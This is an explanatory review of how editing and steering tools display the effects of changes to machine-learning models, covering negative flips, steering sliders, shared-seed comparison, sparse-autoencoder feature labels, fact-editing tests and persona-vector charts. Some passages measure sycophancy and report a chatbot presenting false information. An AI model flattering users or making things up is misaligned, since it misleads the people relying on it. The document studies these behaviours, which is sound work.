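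The researchers also trained two kinds of classifier on 200 examples and retrained them on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. The AUC rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the retrained classifier was wrong on 60% of the examples the old one had classified correctly.

Training can reduce such losses by adding an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

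loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ protects more of the old answers. In the experiments, moderate protection reduced accuracy only a little, but the loss grew as protection increased. After an edit, a tool could let users choose how much of the model's existing behaviour to preserve. The best setting may differ between users, because they rely on the model in different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the training to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some.

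### Newly broken predictions

Researchers now often call a newly broken prediction a negative flip. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces the term to work on image classifiers in 2021, and later studies applied it to language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. This is 1 minus the compatibility score, so the boat network's rate is 4%.

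Accuracy can rise slightly even when an edit breaks many answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) compared versions of several language models and found negative flip rates above 60% for some combinations of update and task. Negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. The highest rates need some caution because the comparison included summaries scored on a continuous scale, where even a slight decline can count as a flip. The updates also replaced whole models, so a user's edit to one model may break far fewer answers.

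A tool would be more helpful if it could warn users which answers were likely to break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available while a model is running could predict this, and found none that worked universally. The study used settings that made each model's answers reproducible, so random variation could not cause a flip. For now, running both versions on the same labelled examples is more dependable.

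*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier methods that keep the old model's predictions alongside the new model's and, for each case, choose between the two answers or combine them. An editing tool could do the same to limit side effects, but it would need a reliable way to choose, since the correct answer is usually unknown once the model is in use.

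### Can people tell whether an update helped?

Without a before-and-after display, people may not notice that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for Civil War portraits with a face-recognition tool. Each person completed eight searches, and the tool used one of two models, chosen at random, for each search. After every search but the first, they said whether the tool was using the same model as before.

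Participants judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, about as often as by guessing. 57% said it had changed when it had, and 62% said so when it had not. The models differed considerably, with the older one returning an average of 378 results and the newer one 20. The interface displayed the number of results and the search time, but neither significantly affected people's judgements. They relied on how accurate the results seemed, which was a poor guide because nearly every search used a different portrait. A user judging an edit by the next few outputs could easily make the same mistake.

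A side-by-side display can help, depending on which examples it contains. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simple agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. Over five rounds, they watched the agent, marked the moves they would have made differently and received an updated agent. The system chose whichever of a set of agents trained in advance agreed best with the corrections. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse.

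After giving corrections on a board, one group of participants saw the old and new agents replay it. A second group saw the agents play a random board, and a third saw the board where the two agents' scores differed most. Participants in these three groups then chose which agent to keep. A fourth group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In that group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards.

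The replay helped people judge local improvements. When an update had helped on the corrected board, people who saw the replay chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most different board. But when an update had failed to improve the agent's average score, the replay group recognised this only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the other group. An agent can improve on the corrected board and get worse elsewhere, just as the boat network improved by day and got worse at night.

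Participants nevertheless rated the replay higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, against 4.55). That makes sense, since the replay showed the situation they had corrected. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both boards, the replay to confirm the requested change and the other to reveal wider effects.

The researchers could easily choose the second board in this experiment because they had a scoring rule that defined good performance on every board. A tool for editing a mail filter or an image classifier could find the cases where two versions disagree most, but without correct labels it could not determine which version was better. The board with the largest difference can also be misleading, since an agent that is better on average may still do much worse on one unusual board.

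## How do language-model tools show what a steering control did?

Most tools for steering language models show the old and new text and let the user judge the effect. The user has to work out how much of the difference came from the control and how much from chance, and whether the control's label describes what it does. Accuracy cannot measure the effect of a control that makes a team announcement warmer or shorter, because the announcement has no correct answer.

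### From thirty drafts to a slider

When a writer enters a prompt in DimSteer, the tool uses a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to generate 30 drafts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For each draft, the tool averages the layer 21 activations over the whole text, giving one point in the latent space. It then runs PCA on the 30 points and keeps up to three directions along which the drafts vary most, whereas the Embedding Comparator used PCA to draw a map.

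These directions have no names, so a second language model reads three drafts from each end of a direction and proposes a label of one or two words. It also picks the end with more of that quality, because PCA does not determine which way a direction points. The tool flips the direction if necessary, so that moving a slider to the right should always mean more of the quality. For a message celebrating a project launch, the labels were "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Tone". Writers can also type in a quality. The tool then compares the model's average activations when it writes with and without that quality, and uses the difference as the direction.

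While the model writes, DimSteer changes the activations at layer 21 for each new word:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Here h is the vector of activations and ‖h‖ is its length. Each v is a slider's direction, scaled to a length of 1, and each α is the slider's value, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the change from a slider proportional to the size of the activations.

Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5. The Formality slider points along the first number and the Enthusiasm slider along the second.

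| Formality | Enthusiasm | Added to h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |
| 0.4 | 0 | (2, 0) | (5, 4) |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | (2, −1) | (5, 3) |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | (7.5, 7.5) | (10.5, 11.5) |

In the last row, the addition is more than twice as long as h. Mallavarapu and Gu chose the limit of 1.5 after trying a range of values and checking whether the text stayed fluent and on task. But the limit applies to each slider separately, so a combination can push the model much harder than any one slider. Three perpendicular sliders at 1.5 would together add about 2.6 times the length of h.

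PCA directions are always perpendicular, so neither slider in the example changes the other's number. A writer's custom direction might not be perpendicular to them. If it were (0.6, 0.8), setting its slider to 0.5 would add (1.5, 2), which would also move the draft towards formality. Even perpendicular sliders can interfere with each other in the text, because later layers combine the numbers in complicated ways.

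### Previews, diffs and Reset

Each slider card in DimSteer shows the label, the current value and sample text from each end of the direction. The samples matter most when the label is vague, because a writer cannot tell what more "Tone" means without them. However, the samples come from the original 30 drafts, which the model wrote without steering. They show how those drafts differed at the two ends, and the steered text may differ in other ways.

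The card also shows the share of the variation among the drafts that the direction accounts for. A high share means that the model varied a lot in this respect, but the label may still be inaccurate and the slider may still work poorly.

After adjusting a control, the writer can turn on a text diff, which highlights what the tool added, deleted or modified in the baseline draft. A typical diff finds the longest sequence of words that both versions contain in the same order and marks everything else. It therefore shows how much the wording changed, which can differ greatly from how much the meaning changed. If "the fix may take an hour" becomes "the fix will take an hour", the diff highlights only one word, even though an estimate has become a promise. It would highlight every word if "thanks for your hard work" became "we appreciate all this effort", which means nearly the same thing.

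Because the diff starts from the baseline, it shows the combined effect of all the sliders. A writer who raises Enthusiasm and then lowers Formality will see both changes marked the same way. To see what the second slider did, the writer would need a diff between the last two drafts.

A Reset button returns the sliders to zero. The tool stores finished drafts, so a writer who goes back to an earlier setting gets the same text. Reusing drafts makes comparison easier, but it can make a slider seem more exact than it is, because the writer never sees what else the model might have written at that setting.

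### Sixteen writers

Mallavarapu and Gu asked 16 people to revise five drafts with DimSteer's sliders and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. Half used the sliders first. The researchers told participants not to type instructions when revising with the sliders.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
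| Success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per draft | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Used the diff | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Felt more in control | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The sliders saved time even though the tool took about 15 seconds to produce a draft for each new setting. All 16 participants wanted to adjust the qualities that the sliders offered, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for them in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but did not know how to express this until a slider called "Dissonance" appeared.

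Participants gave the accuracy of the slider labels a median rating of 5 out of 7, reliably above the midpoint of 4. They were less sure that the sliders "changed only what their labels described". The median for that statement was 4.5, which was not reliably above the midpoint (p = 0.074). Fourteen people said the sliders took less effort, but only half would have chosen them for their own writing. Several wanted to combine sliders with typed instructions, which the full tool allows.

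These ratings record what participants believed about the sliders, and nobody independently checked the steered drafts for side effects. The study also cannot show whether the diff helped, because both versions had it. Nine participants kept it open throughout their slider tasks, so they evidently found it useful.

### The same change, with and without a slider

Suppose a writer raises the Enthusiasm slider and the first word of the draft changes from "Good" to "Great". The slider may have caused this, or the model may have made a different random choice.

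A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every candidate token and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. One way to pick, called the Gumbel-max trick, is to add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. The table uses made-up scores and two sets of random numbers, A and B.

| | "Great" | "Good" | "Fine" | The model writes |
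|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider at zero, set A | 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | "Good" |
| Slider raised, set A | 2.6 + 0.1 = 2.7 | 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | "Great" |
| Slider at zero, set B | 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | "Great" |

Raising the slider with set A changed the word, but so did switching to set B with the slider at zero. A writer who saw only the two drafts could not tell which had caused the change. The difference can also grow, because each word affects the ones after it. Even if the slider had done very little, a diff might then highlight most of the page, much as E-mazing's inbox turned red.

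*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) removes differences caused by chance by giving both versions of a model the same random numbers. In practice, both runs start from the same seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random numbers. Any difference between their outputs must then come from the models. Sharing a seed takes no extra computing time.

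It also makes averages more precise. The researchers show that, if each draft gets a score,

variance with separate seeds = variance with a shared seed + 2 × covariance

The variances describe how much the difference between the two scores varies from one pair of drafts to the next. The covariance is positive if the two versions tend to do well on the same seeds. Suppose a model writes a warm draft half the time, with or without steering. With separate seeds, the variance of the difference is 0.5. If the two versions share seeds and disagree on only one in eight, the variance is 0.125, so a quarter as many pairs would give an equally precise estimate. In the researchers' tests on standard benchmarks, sharing random numbers reduced the samples needed by up to 75%. They compared different models, not one model with and without steering, but they expect the method to help most reliably when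 the models are similar.

Comparing steered and unsteered drafts from a shared seed has two limits. Each random number belongs to a position in the text, so if steering inserts a word near the beginning, the same numbers apply to different points in the two drafts' wording from then on. One seed also gives only one pair of drafts, so a slider that turned "Good" into "Great" on this seed may do nothing on most others.

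A user needs repeated samples to learn what a slider usually does. Suppose 13 of 20 drafts are warm with the slider raised and 8 of 20 are warm without it, all with separate seeds. If the slider did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. A tool could report the two counts instead of showing a single pair of drafts. DimSteer already samples 30 unsteered drafts for every prompt, but it would need repeated steered drafts to report both counts. With its current samples, it could show how many unsteered drafts were as enthusiastic as the steered one.

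*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate what a particular text would have been after an edit to the model, when nobody saved the random numbers used to generate it. The method finds a set of random numbers that could have produced the text, then replays them through the edited model. The result is only an estimate because many sets of random numbers fit the same text, and because another sampling method could give the same probabilities but a different replay.

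The researchers regenerated texts from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 with the same random numbers after steering the models, editing their stored facts or training them further. All three changes had side effects. For instance, steering aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. With fresh random numbers, such differences would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Two replies side by side

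Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inner workings of language models, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions. According to the site's guide, *Steering*, a user picks one or more of these, sets a strength for each with a slider and sends a message. The unmodified model's reply appears on the left and the steered model's on the right. The user can reset the chat or share it as a link.

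Users can also enter a seed to reproduce an output, or set the temperature, which controls how random the text is, to zero. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so any difference between the replies comes from steering. But this setting can hide effects too weak to change which token is most likely. If steering raises the probability of "Great" from 20% to 45% while "Good" stays at 50%, both replies will begin with "Good".

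By default, Neuronpedia adds the strength times the direction and, unlike DimSteer, does not multiply by ‖h‖. The same strength can therefore be a small change in one model and a large one in another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average activation length of 1,577 in the steered layer of a Qwen model and 35 in that of a Llama model. If the direction has a length of 1, a strength of 35 would be about 2% of the average activation length in the Qwen model and 100% in the Llama model. A display could help by showing the strength as a percentage of the activation length.

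*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) presents a simpler interface for people without technical training. Its designers thought existing tools overwhelmed users with too many features to choose from. The interface compares responses directly to help people learn how steering affects what the model writes. In user tests, the most valuable use was creating a persona for a particular purpose.

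In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 14 people tried three chatbots that used steering to match their preferences and one that relied on prompting. The amount of steering correlated with both the content of the replies and what participants preferred, so the controls had an effect, generally in the direction people wanted. Yet participants did not feel significantly more in control or more satisfied than with prompting, even though the prompting baseline was weak. A study of 14 people could easily miss a difference. Participants also chose different interfaces, depending on whether they cared more about control, ease of use or being able to see what the system was doing.

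### When a slider does something other than its label

Many features on Neuronpedia come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The label therefore describes what activates the feature, but strengthening the feature may have a different effect.

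Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give an example from a small Qwen model. The texts that most activated one feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements in which a model points out that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. At a steering strength of 500, it began to write like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers had disappeared, whereas a user raising a slider with this label would expect more of them.

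A similar feature in a Gemma model produced a cleaner change. When the researchers weakened it, the model replaced its disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text remained coherent. A preview at one moderate strength would not have shown either model's change. To show both, a tool would need to display steered samples from several slider settings.

Testing sliders one at a time can also miss problems that appear when they are combined. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features, related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, left a tomato soup recipe and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at once replaced much of the content with placeholders, leaving grammatical sentences that no longer explained anything.

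The team's strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 outputs with the three features suppressed, but only 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the activations just as far in random directions. The strength of the steering alone therefore does not explain the result. The random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so a slider attached to one would still change the output.

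Automatic warnings can miss this kind of damage. Common checks look for text that loops or has an abnormal length. In some of the team's tests, these checks flagged no outputs even though the text had only a third of its normal variety of words. A tool that showed a green tick whenever text passed these checks would falsely reassure users about such outputs.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested how often a feature's label predicts what steering does. They steered 300 random features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on three prompts each, and had another language model compare the steered and unsteered texts. It judged the steered text more relevant to the feature's label in only 6.3% of the 900 cases. The researchers used one fixed steering strength and a model that writes poorly even without steering, so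 other tools may do much better. But the text was also partly random, so some of the successes may have been luck.

The same researchers trained another sparse autoencoder with a penalty on large weights, which left far fewer usable features. Among the 185 of 300 features that received a valid label, steering succeeded in 13.0% of cases. They also scored each label by how well it predicted when its feature would be active. The correlation between this score and steering success was only 0.06 without the penalty and 0.14 with it. A tool that shows such a score beside a slider should therefore not present it as a measure of how well the slider works.

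### Warning users before they move the slider

Finding side effects by experiment takes time, and a user may not know where to look. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which features would cause side effects, using only information available before steering.

One of Duan's two measures, stability, is high if steering changes the scores of possible next words in the same way in every context. Duan records the changes in each context as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and finds the cosine of the angle between each list and the average. The cosine is 1 if the two have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Stability is the mean of these cosines. Suppose steering changes the scores of "warm" and "formal" by (1, 0) in two contexts and by (0, 1) in a third. The average is (0.67, 0.33), the cosines are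 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, and the stability is 0.75. If all three changes had been (1, 0), the stability would have been 1.

The other measure, collateral spread, counts the features in a later layer that move by more than a set amount, and divides the count by the size of the effect on word scores:

collateral spread = other features moved ÷ size of the effect

Dividing by the effect matters because a slider that barely does anything would otherwise look admirably precise.

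Duan measured both for 300 features in each of four models, ranging from Pythia-70M to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Duan then used a simple statistical model to predict them from properties such as how close a feature's direction is to other directions, which features are usually active with it, and how directly it affects word scores. These predictions were better than predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature was active.

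Duan also used the predictions to choose features that the statistical model had not seen, and tested these on new text. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and less likely to disturb other features, an effect called collateral spread. In Pythia they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama only on collateral spread. Gemma showed a partial benefit on collateral spread. The most useful predictor also differed from model to model, so toolmakers would have to fit and test the predictions for their own model.

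If they did, a slider card could carry a note such as "often affects other qualities" before anyone moved the slider. The note would be only a rough guide in a tool like DimSteer, because Duan steered only the last token of each short passage, at one fixed strength, whereas DimSteer steers every token of a whole draft. A feature that works well at low strength may not work well at high strength, as the disclaimer feature showed.

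### Edits to stored facts

An edit that changes a fact is easier to check than one that makes the tone warmer, because there is a right answer. Researchers usually test such an edit in three ways. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the photographer Grete Stern.

| Measure | Test question | Answer wanted | What success tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
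| Efficacy | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola | The model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit |
| Generalisation | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola | The new answer survives a change of wording |
| Specificity | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 | The edit left this unrelated fact alone |

Yang and colleagues call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". A tool that shows only efficacy shows that the edit worked for the original wording of a question, but the edit may fail when the question is reworded. A specificity score depends on the questions used to measure it. The question about a London clock tower is easy to pass because the tower has little to do with Grete Stern. Asking where Stern was born, or whom another photographer married, would be more likely to reveal a side effect.

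Editing methods had often scored close to 100% on efficacy. Yang and colleagues tested six of them on three language models released in 2023 and 2024, using questions that the models had got wrong. Efficacy averaged 96% under the usual tests but 39% when the models had to answer as they would in normal use. Generalisation fell from 78% to 35%.

One reason is that the usual tests give the model part of the correct answer. In a practice called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it got those tokens wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", with each name treated as one token. If the edited model starts with "Henri", the test marks the mistake but then continues from "Horacio", and the model may well add "Coppola" and score one out of two. Without teacher forcing, the model would have to continue from "Henri" and might name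 somebody else.

The usual tests also cut off the answer once it is as long as the correct one. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, replied "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. A test that keeps only the first three words would mark this answer correct. Letting Llama 3 finish its answers reduced the measured efficacy of ROME, an editing method, from 95% to 48%. A plain side-by-side display has an advantage over a score here, because a user who can read the whole answer will see the repetition at once.

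People who maintain a model usually make more than one edit. After 1,000 sequential edits, average efficacy (how often the model gives the new answer) under realistic testing was only about 10% for most methods, though one form of fine-tuning reached 40%. Specificity (how well unrelated knowledge is preserved) averaged 21%, so the edits had also destroyed much of what the models knew about other things. One method, GRACE, had a specificity of 100% but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. An edit that does nothing will always leave unrelated facts alone, so a display should show efficacy whenever it shows specificity.

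Edits that work at first can also fail later. In another experiment, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch's efficacy was initially high but dropped sharply as they added the others. A tick shown beside an edit when the user makes it may therefore become out of date unless the tool retests that edit after every later one.

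## Do readings of a model's activations help users predict its behaviour?

Retesting a language model after every edit is slow because the model has to generate new answers each time. It is quicker to forecast the model's behaviour from its activations straight after the edit. Karny and colleagues tried this in their 2025 companion study and call it neural transparency. When a user submits a system prompt, their tool reads the activations at the prompt's last token and charts the personality the chatbot is likely to have, before the chatbot has written anything.

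### From a prompt to a chart

The tool scores each prompt on eight scales. Five cover qualities a user might want, such as empathy and humour. The other three concern safety: toxicity, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts). Each scale has a trait at either end, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", making 16 traits in total.

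To build the empathy scale, the researchers had one language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts, asking for compassion or detachment, and 40 questions about situations that call for empathy. Llama-3.2-3B, the small model behind the chatbots, answered every question under each of the ten prompts. Another model rated the 400 answers, and the researchers kept those that showed the requested trait. They averaged the activations over the empathetic answers and subtracted the average for the unempathetic ones. They call the resulting direction in the latent space a persona vector.

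A prompt's score is the distance its activations extend along that direction:

s = a·b ÷ ‖b‖

Here a is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, b is the persona vector and ‖b‖ is its length. The tool finds a·b by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the activations average (2, 3) for empathetic answers and (−1, −1) for unempathetic ones. The persona vector is then (3, 4), with a length of 5. A prompt with activations of (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.

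Raw scores cover different ranges on different scales, so the tool divides positive scores by the highest score from a set of deliberately extreme prompts, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. The table uses assumed values of 5 for the highest score and −2 for the lowest.

| Activations | Raw score | On the chart |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | Empathetic, 40% |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | Empathetic, 22% |
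| (4, −3) | 0 | Neither |
| (1, −2) | −1 | Unempathetic, 50% |

The last prompt gets a higher percentage than the first, although its raw score is only half as far from zero, so percentages at opposite ends of the scale are hard to compare. The chart labels the second prompt mildly empathetic, although it lies exactly halfway between the two averages. The formula does not guarantee that a score of zero means neutral behaviour.

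The chart is a sunburst, a ring of wedges that extend further outwards as the scores rise. Green marks desirable traits, red marks potentially harmful ones and grey marks the rest. The overall shape lets users see a personality quickly, but it can change for reasons that have little to do with personality. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A user who adds a sentence may therefore see the wedges shrink even if the chatbot's behaviour stays the same.

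### Checking the scores

To test the scores, the researchers had a language model write system prompts meant to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounted for.

R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, so the requested level explained only about a third of the variation in hallucination scores. The researchers suggest that hallucination is harder to produce on demand than a warm or formal tone. They also chose to read the model layer with the highest average R² on these same prompts, which probably inflated the figures somewhat.

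A high R² shows that the score reflects the instructions in a prompt, which the chatbot may not follow. If a prompt included an instruction to be completely honest and the chatbot then made things up, a high honesty score would still count as a success in this test. The chart did match the chatbot's behaviour for one participant, who had asked for honesty. It indicated that the model was not prioritising honesty, and "Then the bot presented false information." Measuring how often the chart matches behaviour would require rating the replies of many chatbots and comparing the ratings with the scores.

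### Eighty companions

In the experiment, 42 people saw the chart and 38 saw a list of trait definitions instead. Everyone had ten minutes to chat. Changing the prompt restarted the conversation, and people in the chart group then had to generate a new chart.

| Average result | Without chart | With chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.78 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | 0.45 |
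| Got the character they wanted (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | 0.32 |
| Trust after the chat (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | 0.04 |

The chart group made about 27 revisions in total, so at least 15 of the 42 people never changed their prompt. They had no second chart to compare with the first, so it served only as a preview. The final chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups. People still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05.

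The difference in trust was the only significant result among seven questionnaire outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If there were no real effects, seven independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. That figure is rough because these outcomes overlap. A simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.007 instead of 0.05. The chart group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart. That gap could easily be chance, but it helps explain why the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

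The chart may have raised trust, but the chatbots users made with it did not score any better. Karny and colleagues argue that this need not be bad, because users saw evidence of how their prompts affected the model and did not become overconfident about predicting it. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate. For instance, none of the prompts activated the "toxic" trait, and a user who could see that had some reason to worry less.

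The researchers offer several explanations for the lack of other effects. The task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive companion produce an acceptable one. People also had only one session and ten minutes of chat, which several found too short. Perhaps they needed reminding to think about the chart, or an indication of which words in their prompt had raised which trait. The study also had only 80 participants, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and could have missed a modest benefit.

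### Did people misjudge 11 traits out of 15?

Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The researchers compared the guesses people made before the chart appeared with the scores, not with anything a chatbot wrote. In an interview for MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn said that people "incorrectly predicted its personality" on these traits, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

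On all 15 traits, higher guesses tended to go with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People could tell roughly which prompts would score higher, even when their guesses were too high or too low overall. Suppose three people guess 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for empathy, and their prompts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The guesses correlate perfectly with the scores, but each is 0.4 too high.

The size of that gap depends on what 1.0 means. On the chart, it is the highest score that the deliberately extreme prompts reached. A participant might have taken it to mean "as empathetic as a good companion should be", and by that standard their guess about the replies might have been right. The researchers add that a single rating from 0 to 10 had to cover both ends of a scale. This left only five steps for each end and may have made people's guesses look more extreme than they were.

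The 11 errors also overlap because they come from eight scales, so someone who guesses too high for "honest" will tend to guess too low for "sycophantic". Karny and colleagues see a bias towards optimism, since people overestimated empathy, encouragement, honesty and factual accuracy and underestimated sycophancy. But the largest gap was for "serious", a neutral trait that people underestimated. Factual accuracy belongs to the hallucination scale, which had the least reliable scores.

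### Predictions after seeing the chart

In the 2026 follow-up, people rated the chatbot again after using the display. Karny and colleagues switched to a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, because smaller models, including the one from the first study, behaved too inconsistently in conversation. They also cut the scales to six, each with an R² of at least 0.90. As before, they calculated R² by comparing the scores with the behaviour requested in synthetic prompts, not with the model's replies.

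All 246 participants first used a chatbot without a display. In a second session, 81 again had no display, 85 saw a static chart of the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message. The updating version also had a panel showing how a trait's score changed over the conversation, and flagged the trait that had changed most since the last message. It was therefore a before-and-after display, with each new message serving as an edit.

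People rated the chatbot on all six scales before and after chatting for ten minutes. The researchers put the ratings and scores on a common range from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error:

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six scales)

In the first session, the average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.63 after it for a chatbot with an ordinary assistant's prompt, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for one told to be bold and willing to play characters. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading the replies did not help people understand the model. Alternatively, the scores may be a poor guide to how the replies come across, in which case reading the replies carefully could move people further from the scores.

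In the second session, people with either display gave ratings closer to the scores than people with none. After the chat, their errors were 0.36 standard deviations smaller, so a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. People with the updating display had errors 0.32 standard deviations smaller than people with the fixed one when their ratings were compared with the average score over the conversation. The difference was not significant when the comparison used the first or last score.

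The researchers describe the ratings before the chat as mainly a check that people could read the chart. They argue the later ratings required real understanding, because people had to judge the whole conversation and could not copy one reading. But someone could watch the empathy wedge for ten minutes, estimate its average and do well without reading any replies.

Two participants' sessions show why it matters what users' ratings are judged against. One, who had the fixed chart, found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. Its score had started at 0.08 but dropped to −0.65 partway through. The participant could not see this drop, so the score matched an independent impression of the text. The other participant asked for advice on making friends, mostly ignored the updating display, and gave the chatbot the maximum empathy rating of 1. The score had been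 negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, although the replies read as supportive. In the study, this counts as a large error, but the participant may have described the replies correctly.

Karny and colleagues prefer activations to text because a model might favour agreeing with a user over being accurate without this showing in its wording, and activations could reveal it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that movement along one direction in the models' activations predicted when they would slip into harmful or bizarre replies. But that result concerns a different direction in other models, so the six scales need their own test. Researchers could have independent readers rate the transcripts, or ask participants to predict the chatbot's reply to a new message.

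In the follow-up, trust rose only among people without a display (by 0.27 points out of 7), which complicates the earlier result. That group was also the only one to become more confident that they could predict the chatbot (by 0.41 points). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempered overconfidence. But a significant rise in one group and not in the others does not establish that the groups differed, and the rise in confidence was only just significant (p = 0.046).

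### Readings that users can change

Even an accurate reading may describe information that the model contains but does not use. One way to check is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets beginners do this by dragging. The tool shows the words closest to the activations at each layer. In one example, the user copies a layer's activations at "Tower", from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, into a prompt that begins "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The reading had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so the top word in a reading is not necessarily the word the model will produce.

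In a study of 61 people, Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with a popular tool that explains how language models are built. PatchLens users reported less mental demand and were far more likely to try their own prompts (21 of 32, against 1 of 29 users of the other tool), but a knowledge test afterwards was inconclusive about whether they had learned more.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that combines readings and controls in an ordinary chat window. It shows what the chatbot's activations imply about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can set any of these values by hand and have the chatbot answer again.

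The readings come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 50% and a total of 2 becomes 88%. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on thousands of synthetic conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. The best probes identified each user attribute 94% to 98% of the time on conversations kept out of training.

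The controls steer the model using directions from a second set of probes. To test them, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute and generated two answers to each, one for each of two contrasting kinds of user. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the users correctly for 93% to 100% of the pairs, against 50% by chance. When the probes that were best at reading an attribute were used as controls instead, the result was lower, at 80% to 93%. The dashboard therefore uses one direction to display the user's gender and another to change it.

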